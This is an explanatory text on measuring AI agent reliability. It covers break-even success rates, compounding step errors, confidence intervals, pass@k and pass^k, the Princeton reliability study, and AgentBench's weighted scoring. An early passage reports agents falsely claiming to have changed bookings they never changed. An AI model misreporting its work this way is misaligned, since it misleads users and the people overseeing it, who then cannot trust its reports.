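Both measures treat the worst outcome as 0, but a failed run can leave the user worse off than no run at all. Suppose a success is worth V, a failure does damage L, and every attempt costs c in fees and checking time. With success rate p, the average value of delegating a task is

pV − (1 − p)L − c

and delegation pays when p is greater than (L + c) / (V + L).

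Suppose an airline saves 10 dollars of staff time when an agent changes a booking correctly, loses 40 dollars when it changes one incorrectly, and spends 1 dollar per attempt. An agent that succeeds 78% of the time loses an average of 2 dollars per request (7.80 − 8.80 − 1.00). At 90%, it gains an average of 4 dollars (9 − 4 − 1). The break-even success rate is (40 + 1)/(10 + 40), or 82%. If failures did no harm, the agent would pay for itself at any success rate above 10%.

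L depends heavily on whether anyone notices the failure. If an agent admits that it could not change a booking, a clerk can take over for a few dollars, but if it reports a change it never made, the customer finds out at the airport. The false claims of success that Advani counted therefore raise L, although they leave p unchanged.

### Why accurate steps can add up to failed tasks

An agent may get almost every step right and still fail most long tasks. If a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right independently with probability p, and any error fails the task, then the chance of success is pⁿ. With 98% accuracy per step over 50 steps, that is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.

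*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up.

| Step accuracy | Success over 50 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 35 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can manage ten times longer, even though its score on a test of single steps rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

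The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns dropped as the run went on.

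To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, it was less accurate than at the start, so the length of the history also reduced accuracy. Larger models showed the same effect, but models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected by earlier errors.

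Agents in realistic environments also make mistakes in clusters. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps after a correct one. Hard tasks probably account for some of this, since they produce more errors throughout. Agents failed to recover in 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake, but they still solved the task in the other 30% or so. The pⁿ formula would put that figure at zero, because it counts any run with a mistake as a failure.

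An agent's ability to recover from errors can greatly affect how often it succeeds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model that uses invented parameters. A run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of repairing a contaminated run, about 60% survive, even though it makes new errors at the same rate.

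Uneven difficulty also makes the formula inaccurate, even if the agent never recovers from an error. Suppose an agent has 100% step accuracy on half of its tasks and 96% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 98%, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 36% over 50 steps. The actual rate is about 56%, because all the errors fall in the same half of the tasks.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the prediction on chains of up to 20 software subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them alone, so its predicted success rate on a chain of 20 was about 35%. Its actual rate was 72.7%. According to the paper, part of the gap arises because an agent that handles the early subtasks in a given setting tends to handle the later ones too. The rest comes from the grading, which checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on, so some errors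 don't count as failures.

Recovery seems to depend on whether the agent can see that something went wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually got past explicit error messages, though often after long trial and error. They did worse with details they had read early on and were not reminded of. Building recovery into the harness can make it more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors as it goes. For agents in general, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It instead describes a split between runs that go fine and runs that go badly off course.

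### How far to trust a success rate

A success rate from a few dozen tasks is a rough estimate. If the tasks are a random sample and the agent attempts each one once, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For 39 successes on 50 tasks, p is 0.78 and the standard error is 5.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 78% ± 11.5 points, or roughly 66% to 90%. The airline's break-even point of 82% lies inside that range, so 50 tasks are too few to tell whether this agent would make or lose money. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take more than 700 tasks.

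The standard error formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes all 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true success rate is certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from about 93% to 100% in that case.

For an expected score, the standard error is the standard deviation of the run scores divided by √n. Scores between 0 and 1 never vary more than all-or-nothing scores with the same average, so partial credit usually gives a more precise estimate from the same number of tasks. But a precise expected score doesn't make up for an unknown success rate, because the two measure different things.

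Running each task again is a tempting way to get more data, but ten runs of one task are not ten tasks. Suppose the agent always passes 39 of the 50 tasks and always fails the other 11. Ten runs of each produce 500 results and no new information about how it would do on a fresh task. Anyone who enters n = 500 in the formula will get ±3.6 points when the honest figure is still ±11.5. In general, if the true success rate varies from task to task with variance B, and the chance variation between runs of the same task averages W, then k runs of each of n tasks give

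standard error = √( (B + W/k) / n )

More runs per task shrink only the second term. With B = 0.12 and W = 0.05, for instance, going from one run per task to ten narrows the interval from about ±11.5 to ±9.8 but costs ten times as much. Repeated runs are worthwhile for other reasons, such as measuring consistency, and they make the estimate more precise for someone who cares only about those 50 tasks.

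Comparing two agents is easier than measuring either one, provided both attempt the same tasks. Suppose agent A passes 39 of 50 tasks and agent B passes 32:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 31 | 8 |
| A fails | 1 | 10 |

Treating the results as two separate samples gives a difference in success rate of 14 points ± 18, which could easily be chance. But the agents got the same result on 41 tasks, and those tasks provide no evidence about which agent is better. A paired comparison takes the difference in score on each task and computes the standard error of those differences. This gives 14 points ± 11, which is reasonable evidence that A is better. Evaluators need results for every task to do this, and many leaderboards publish only the totals.

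None of these intervals accounts for grader error or for differences between the benchmark's tasks and the work a user has in mind. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not fix either problem.

### How few tasks preserve a ranking

Large samples are expensive when each task takes a full agent run. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) reports that running one agent on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks had a median cost of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. Ndzomga uses past results from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations to examine how many tasks an evaluator could drop without changing the agents' ranking.

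One proposed rule is to keep only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't show which of two agents is better. In the statistical model behind the rule, the information a task gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an agent passes. This is highest when half the agents pass.

On seven of the benchmarks, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, from 1,006 to 373 in total. The short versions ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement averaged 0.95 for agents left out of the task selection and 0.93 for agents in a harness not used in the selection. Random subsets of the same size did nearly as well on some benchmarks but were unreliable on others. For Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending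 on which tasks were drawn. Keeping only the hardest tasks worked worst, because most agents fail all of them.

Predicting an agent's actual score on the full benchmark was much harder. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, scores on the short version explained only 65% of the variation in full scores when the harness was new, down from 90%. Ndzomga therefore recommends using a shortened benchmark to report rankings, not raw scores. Rankings are enough for choosing between agents, but the airline needs a value for p, which can't be estimated from a pass rate on tasks picked for medium difficulty.

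The rule also has practical limits. An evaluator must first run five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and closer to 15 for stable results. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, were in the middle band, which is too few to use. If agents suddenly improve, the chosen tasks can also fall outside the band, and the evaluator then has to go back to the full set.

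The agreement figures also make the short scores look somewhat more reliable than they are. The short and full scores come from the same runs, so a lucky pass on a retained task raises both, and the overall figure includes many easy comparisons between strong and weak agents. Even with the best method for each benchmark, the short scores put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order when the harness was new. Those are probably the closely matched pairs that a buyer would most want to tell apart.

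## Repeated attempts: pass@k, pass^k and consistency

An agent with a 60% success rate on 100 tasks may solve the same 60 every time, or it may have a 60% chance of solving each one. Running each task once doesn't distinguish these cases, so evaluators run each task several times and calculate two more measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averages over tasks, and at k = 1 both equal the ordinary success rate.

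### Estimating both from a few runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k along with τ-bench, estimate the two measures for that task as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 when b is larger than a.

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs (n = 8, c = 6) and k = 4, there are 70 ways to pick four of the runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two runs failed, so every group of four includes a success and pass@4 is 1.

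Six of the eight runs succeeded. Picking one successful run leaves five successes among the remaining seven runs, so the chance that four different runs all succeed is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5, which is 0.21 again. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives (6/8)⁴, or 0.32, which is too high because it can count the same success more than once.

The evaluator doesn't know the agent's true chance of success, and the number of successes in eight runs depends on luck. The lower figure can therefore be correct even though an agent with a true 75% chance would succeed four times in a row 32% of the time.

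| Successes in 8 runs | Estimate of pass^4 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over many evaluations, true chance 75% | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The estimators for pass^k and pass@k are both unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, while the shortcut for pass^k is too high. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the pass@k estimator averages over every group of k observed runs. A pass@k estimate of 1 does not mean that success is certain. If each attempt had a 75% chance of success, about one in 256 groups of four attempts would contain no success.

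### Failures cluster on particular tasks

In 2024, an agent running GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues took this as a sign that agents were inconsistent. If the agent had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸), so it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and much less often on others.

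Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, which worded the same request differently each time. The agent ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word.

METR describes a similar split for an agent running GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks were close to the agent's time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts a 50% success rate. METR normally runs each task six times, so "always" can slightly overstate the agent's consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs about half the time.

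With a split like this, pass^k cannot fall below a third and pass@k cannot rise above two thirds, however large k gets. Anthropic's guide says that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%. That is true only if the agent's result is uncertain on every task.

Current agents show the same clustering, to very different degrees. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of financial auditing tasks, reports eight runs per task.

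| Model | Success rate | Pass^8 | Pass^8 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | below 0.001 |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed every run on 44% of the tasks and only some runs on another 43%, so it passed at least one run on 87%. It failed every run on the remaining 13%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 look identical on a single attempt, but GLM-5.2 passes a core of tasks every time, while Kimi K3 passes practically none that consistently.

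In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5%, and passed all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, had a success rate of 51.7%. It passed at least once on 89.4% of tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%, so its results were mixed on more than three quarters of the tasks, and most of its failures were on tasks it passed in other runs.

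Pass^20 is a severe test, because an agent with a 97% chance of passing a task on each run would pass all 20 runs only 54% of the time. A low pass^k at large k can come from a few serious weaknesses or many small ones, and plotting pass^k from k = 1 upwards helps to show which.

### Which measure fits which use

Pass@k suits work where someone can check the attempts easily and a failed attempt does no harm. A coding agent can write ten fixes for a bug and keep one that passes the tests. Without a reliable check, the user can't tell which of the ten fixes is good. Pass@k is also the wrong measure for refunds, because a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person.

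Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same treatment every time. But if an online shop's requests resembled τ-bench's retail tasks and each customer asked once, the GPT-4o agent would serve about 61% of customers whether it failed on the same requests each time or at random. Consistency helps the shop because it can find the requests the agent always gets wrong and send them to staff, whereas if the agent fails at random, the shop has to check everything.

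Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue for repeated runs from the standpoint of engineers who certify machines. They argue that average accuracy measures capability but not whether a system will keep performing correctly over repeated use. They recommend reporting whether all k attempts succeed.

Developers also use these measures for diagnosis. According to Anthropic, if a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that the agent can find solutions but not consistently, which is a reason to try further training. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the agent will achieve after that training.

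### The Princeton reliability study

Running the same task again tests only one way an agent can be unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
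| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Ran each task five times and compared outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, reformatted data and made some tool calls fail |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Had a language model look for violations in the trajectory |

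The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks in which an earlier audit had found no errors. Before the GAIA tests, the researchers closed leaks that exposed the benchmark's answers.

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores

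(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The scale is symmetrical, so one success scores the same as four.

This formula corrects the one in the preprint, which divided the variance of a task's runs by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. The error was in using the version of the variance meant for estimating a wider population from a sample. For pass/fail results, that version is K/(K − 1) times too large, where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the score was −0.25, which the software raised to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times.

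The final version divides the plain variance, p(1 − p), by 1/4, its largest possible value, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Four outside readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's tracker. The new formula measures consistency in the observed runs, so it tends to overstate the agent's underlying consistency when runs are few. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.20.

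Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and succeeds on 42 of them, or 70%. It states 50% confidence on 40 others and succeeds on 20. The first group is off by 0.2 and the second by nothing, so calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.88.

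An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its ratings which results to check. The study therefore also measures discrimination, the chance that a success has a higher confidence rating than a failure.

Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

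Calibration clearly improved in recent models, but outcome consistency improved little, and discrimination got worse on GAIA for some of the newest models. Most agents handled failed tool calls well, yet some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order.

The overall score exaggerates the contrast with accuracy. It is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with safety reported separately. No agent scored below 0.84 on robustness, so a third of the score had little room to rise. The results for outcome consistency and discrimination are better evidence of slow progress than the gap between the trends in accuracy and the overall score.

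The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of task. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran agents three times on cases that required finding the root cause of a fault. Replacing the model Luna with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points. The share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the stronger model mainly improved consistency. With Luna, one harness scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs, enough variation to change which harness looks best.

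Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In response to the objection that capable agents will become reliable anyway, they agree that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from that point.

### Does an agent that always fails count as consistent?

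An agent that fails every run of every task scores 1 for consistency under (2p − 1)². Its pass^k is 0, because pass^k measures ability and consistency together. Rabanser and colleagues want to measure consistency alone because, they argue, developers can investigate a fixed set of failures and users can work around them.

On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues noticed a similar effect on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them.

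Part of this comes from the formula. For an agent with overall accuracy a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², the value it takes when every task has the same success rate. That minimum is 0.44 at 16.7% accuracy and almost 0 at 50.3%, so the weaker agent starts with a large advantage. One remedy is to measure what share of the distance between its own minimum and 1 each agent covers. By that measure, the least accurate agent scores about 0.64 and drops from fifth place to about twelfth, while the agent with 79.0% accuracy scores about 0.80 and stays first.

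The objection is therefore right about comparisons between agents of different accuracy. It also weakens the study's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but smaller models may score as consistent because they fail more tasks on every attempt. Between agents of similar accuracy, the metric works as intended. The overall reliability score is also less affected, since it includes predictability, and the least accurate agent comes last on it.

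### How results change on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, examined whether reliability falls as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of estimated human working time. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. These are the results in the simpler harness:

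| Human working time | Success rate | Software, partial credit | Web research, partial credit | Documents, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Scores on software tasks fell by half, while scores on document tasks barely changed. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much work it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long.

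Khanal and colleagues define their "reliability decay curve" using pass^k, but their main results are success rates and partial credit. Their evidence that agents become less consistent on long tasks is therefore weaker than their evidence that long tasks are harder. The paper also mislabels τ-bench's 25% as "pass@8", which can't be lower than the agent's 61% success rate on a single attempt.

For the four strongest models in the study, the variance in success from task to task was 2.4 to 2.6 times larger on longer tasks than on shorter ones, while for the weakest it shrank. Khanal and colleagues call the increase a "capability signature", but most of it follows from the success rates alone. The variance of pass/fail results is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones.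 That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, close to the reported 2.6.

The paper also concludes that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if errors were independent. Its test treats tasks of 5–30 minutes as twice as long as the shortest ones, and tasks of 30–120 minutes as four times as long. With these lengths, the published success rates fall faster than predicted for about half the models on the 5–30 minute tasks, but for only two of the ten on the 30–120 minute tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that agents get worse as they work. In its long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

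For someone choosing an agent, the most useful result is that the ranking changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest, with 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were about level on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but scored 34.3% and 54.5% on the longest. The second harness gave agents a scratchpad for notes, but on tasks over 30 minutes it raised none of the ten models' partial-credit scores and lowered six of them.

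## Combining many environments into one score: AgentBench

An agent that handles bookings well may do badly with a database, so someone choosing a model for general use wants results from many environments, and usually wants them combined into one score. AgentBench was the first broad attempt to provide both. Liu and colleagues built it because most earlier agent benchmarks covered a single environment, often a text game with a short list of allowed actions.

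### Eight environments in three groups

| Group | Environment | What the agent does | Test tasks | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Operating system | Types commands into a Linux terminal | 144 | Success rate |
| Code | Database | Looks up or changes records with SQL, the standard database language | 300 | Success rate |
| Code | Knowledge graph | Answers questions by following links between facts | 150 | F1 |
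| Games | Card game | Commands a team of fish against another team | 20 | Reward |
| Games | Lateral thinking puzzles | Explains a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | 50 | Game progress |
| Games | Household | Finds, cleans and moves objects in a house described in text | 50 | Success rate |
| Web | Shopping | Searches a simulated shop and buys a product | 200 | Reward |
| Web | Browsing | Picks the next action on a web page | 100 | Step success |

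In the operating-system tasks, the agent has eight turns to answer a question or change something on the machine, and scripts then check the result. The database score is the average of three success rates, for looking up, inserting and updating records. The knowledge graph is Freebase, which covers more than 45 million people, places and things and the relations between them. It is too large for a model to read, so the agent explores it with seven tools. Every question needs at least five tool calls.

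The card game's reward is 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate, so a losing agent still earns credit for any damage it deals. In the puzzles, another language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, acts as host. It is given the hidden explanation, answers the agent's questions and judges which key points the agent has worked out. Game progress is the share of key points worked out. Shopping uses the WebShop environment and its additive partial credit.

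The browsing agent receives a saved copy of a page, rather than a live site, and a list of the actions already taken. It then chooses the next element to click or fill in from a multiple-choice list. Step success is the share of steps it gets right. Liu and colleagues report this measure because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole browsing tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested 27 models, eight commercial and 19 open-weight, at temperature 0. Each model attempted each task once, without search strategies, because the researchers wanted to test the cheapest and most common way of running an agent. They prompted the models to write a thought and then an action, usually after showing a worked example. When a conversation grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest messages and added a note giving the number removed.

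Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fairer, but a strict format can hide a model's ability. In one database run, GPT-4's reply explained how to write an update command and gave a template, but didn't use the required format. The rules treat any reply that breaks the format as an immediate failure.

### What "real-world" covers

Only two of the environments that Liu and colleagues describe as "real-world challenges" have the agent use ordinary working software, a Linux system and a MySQL database. Both run in isolated containers, and no users depend on them. The shop is simulated, although its products come from Amazon. The card game is a simplified version of one from a student programming contest.

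The paper counts five environments as new, but some of their tasks have older sources. The database questions come from five published datasets, which gpt-3.5-turbo expanded and reworded. The knowledge-graph questions come from three others. About half of the operating-system tasks came from people, many of whom adapted questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. GPT-4 wrote most of the other half, which may have made those tasks easier for GPT-4 than for other models.

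None of AgentBench's environments includes a customer who changes their mind, a colleague to consult or a job that lasts for hours. Its scores are therefore better evidence of skills that such work might require than of how well an agent would do that work.

### How the overall score works

The eight metrics measure different things, and average scores range from 3.5 for the puzzles to 30.7 for shopping. Liu and colleagues divide a model's score in each environment by the average of all 27 models there, and then average the eight ratios:

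overall score = (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + … + s₈/m₈) / 8

where s is the model's score in an environment and m is the average score there. GPT-4's result works out as follows:

| Environment | GPT-4 | Average of 27 models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
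| Household | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |

The eight ratios add up to 32.06, so their average is 4.01. A score of 1 is average for the 2023 models, so GPT-4 did about four times as well as the average model. That average is low because most of the 27 models were small open-weight ones that failed nearly everything in several environments.

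Liu and colleagues argue for the weighting on the grounds that, in a plain mean, environments with high scores, such as shopping, would outweigh those with low scores. This is only partly right, because a high average does not by itself affect a ranking. If every model gained 20 points in shopping, every plain mean would rise by 2.5 and the ranking would stay the same.

An environment's influence on the combined score depends on how widely its scores are spread. Across all 27 models, shopping scores ranged from 0.3 to 64.1, but among the eight commercial models they ranged only from 49.7 to 64.1, while household scores ranged from 16 to 78. An evaluator who wants each environment to have equal influence could divide its scores by their standard deviation, which measures spread.

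### What the weights do to the ranking

Because scores are divided by the average for each test, a point in the puzzles counts almost nine times as much as a point in shopping (30.7 / 3.5 = 8.8). The puzzle test also has fewer tasks, so each one changes a model's puzzle score more. Solving one more puzzle completely adds 0.07 to the overall score, as much as about 35 more perfect purchases. That 0.07 is larger than the published gap between Claude 2 (2.49) and the older Claude 1.3 (2.44).

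The imbalance grows as models improve. An agent with perfect marks in every environment would score about 10.1, with 35% of that total coming from the puzzles and 4% from shopping. That 35% depends on the judgments of gpt-3.5-turbo, which was already weaker than the best models it was grading in 2023.

Weighting can also reverse the order of two models. Llama-2-70b beats the smaller Llama-2-13b on the overall score, 0.78 to 0.77, but loses on the plain mean, 9.8 to 11.3. The smaller model's largest lead is in shopping, where it scored 25.3 against 5.6, and the weights shrink that lead more than any other. Liu and colleagues were surprised that the two models did about equally well, and suggested that the larger one had received too little training. But the models were similar only in total, since the larger one scored more than twice as high on the operating-system tasks despite doing so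 much worse at shopping.

The weights also depend on which models happened to be in the test. Suppose the researchers had tested only the eight commercial models. The average household score would have been 36.3 instead of 13.0, because the open-weight models rarely completed a household task. The average browsing score would have risen only from 11.6 to 15.6. A browsing point would then count more than twice as much as a household point, whereas in the published score the two count about the same. Recalculating the totals from the published results reverses the order of the models in second, third and fourth place:

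| Model | Published score | Weights from the eight commercial models | Plain mean | Average rank among 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 1.83 | 49.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2.49 | 1.07 | 33.3 | 6.1 |
| Claude 1.3 | 2.44 | 1.12 | 32.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.32 | 1.14 | 29.9 | 3.6 |

The scores in individual environments have not changed. The models dropped from the calculation scored far below these four overall, but whether they were included determined which of the four came second.

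GPT-4 comes first by every method. It beat Claude 2 in seven environments and lost the eighth, shopping, by 0.3 points, so only a scheme that put nearly all the weight on shopping could rank Claude 2 higher. An overall score is a safe guide to leads this large and consistent, but the order of the next three models depends mostly on how the scores are combined.

### Other ways to combine the results

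A plain mean is the easiest to understand, and a model's score does not change when other models are added or removed. But it counts a point of step success the same as a point of whole-task success. The weighted score does not solve this, because dividing by an average puts the numbers on a similar scale without giving them the same meaning.

Ranking the models in each environment and averaging the ranks avoids the problem of combining different units, but it ignores the size of each gap, so a lead of 0.3 points can count as much as one of 30. Average ranks also depend on which models are included. Claude 2 has a better average rank than Claude 1.3 among the eight commercial models (3.8 against 4.3) but a worse one among all 27, because it scored zero in browsing, which puts it last of eight in one case and last of 27 in the other. That zero may reflect a problem with reading Claude 2's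 replies more than a lack of ability, since even Dolly-12b, which solved almost nothing elsewhere, scored 9 in browsing.

A geometric mean multiplies the eight scores together and takes the eighth root. Dividing all the scores in one environment by the same number changes every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking no longer depends on which models set the average. However, a single zero makes the result zero, so Claude 2, which has a zero, would come joint last.

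Evaluators can also publish a profile, which lists the separate scores without a total. In 2023, a company with mainly database work could have seen from a profile that GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than GPT-4 on those tasks (36.7 to 32.0), although its overall score was much lower. The company could also weight the scores to match its own mix of work. A profile does not settle which model is best in general, but the table above suggests that this question often has no stable answer.

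Many newer benchmarks publish both a combined score and separate scores for different kinds of task. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making tasks, reports a normalised total and scores for six categories. A small fine-tuned model has the highest total and leads four categories. GPT-5 mini leads in generalization, and an agent trained by conventional reinforcement learning leads in tasks with several agents. On one hard resource-management task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 76% of the time and GPT-5 mini 12%, though GPT-5 mini did better on most navigation tasks.

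Evaluators also have to decide how to treat runs that produce nothing to measure. *CogArena* (2026) put four models through psychology-style experiments. GPT-5.4 nano averaged 36.1 over all sessions, and a Qwen3 model averaged 26.4. But Qwen3 led by 48.3 to 45.7 when the averages included only sessions that the models finished well enough to measure. Qwen3 finished 41 of 100 sessions that well, compared with 63 for GPT-5.4 nano. The average over all sessions is therefore closer to what a user would experience. The other average is a better measure of how a model performs when it finishes, although those sessions may have been easier.

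### The results of 2023 and the years since

The clearest result in 2023 was the gap between commercial models, which averaged 2.15 overall, and open-weight models, which averaged 0.51. The best open-weight model, CodeLlama-34b, scored 0.96, below the weakest commercial model at 1.25. Liu and colleagues excluded open-weight models larger than 70 billion parameters because of limited computing power, so the comparison was partly between large and small models.

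GPT-4 came first in six of the eight environments. Because it succeeded on 78% of the household tasks, AgentBench calls it practically usable there, but also states that even GPT-4 does not yet qualify as a practically usable agent. The household rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 tasks, and the card game result is even rougher because it comes from 20 test games.

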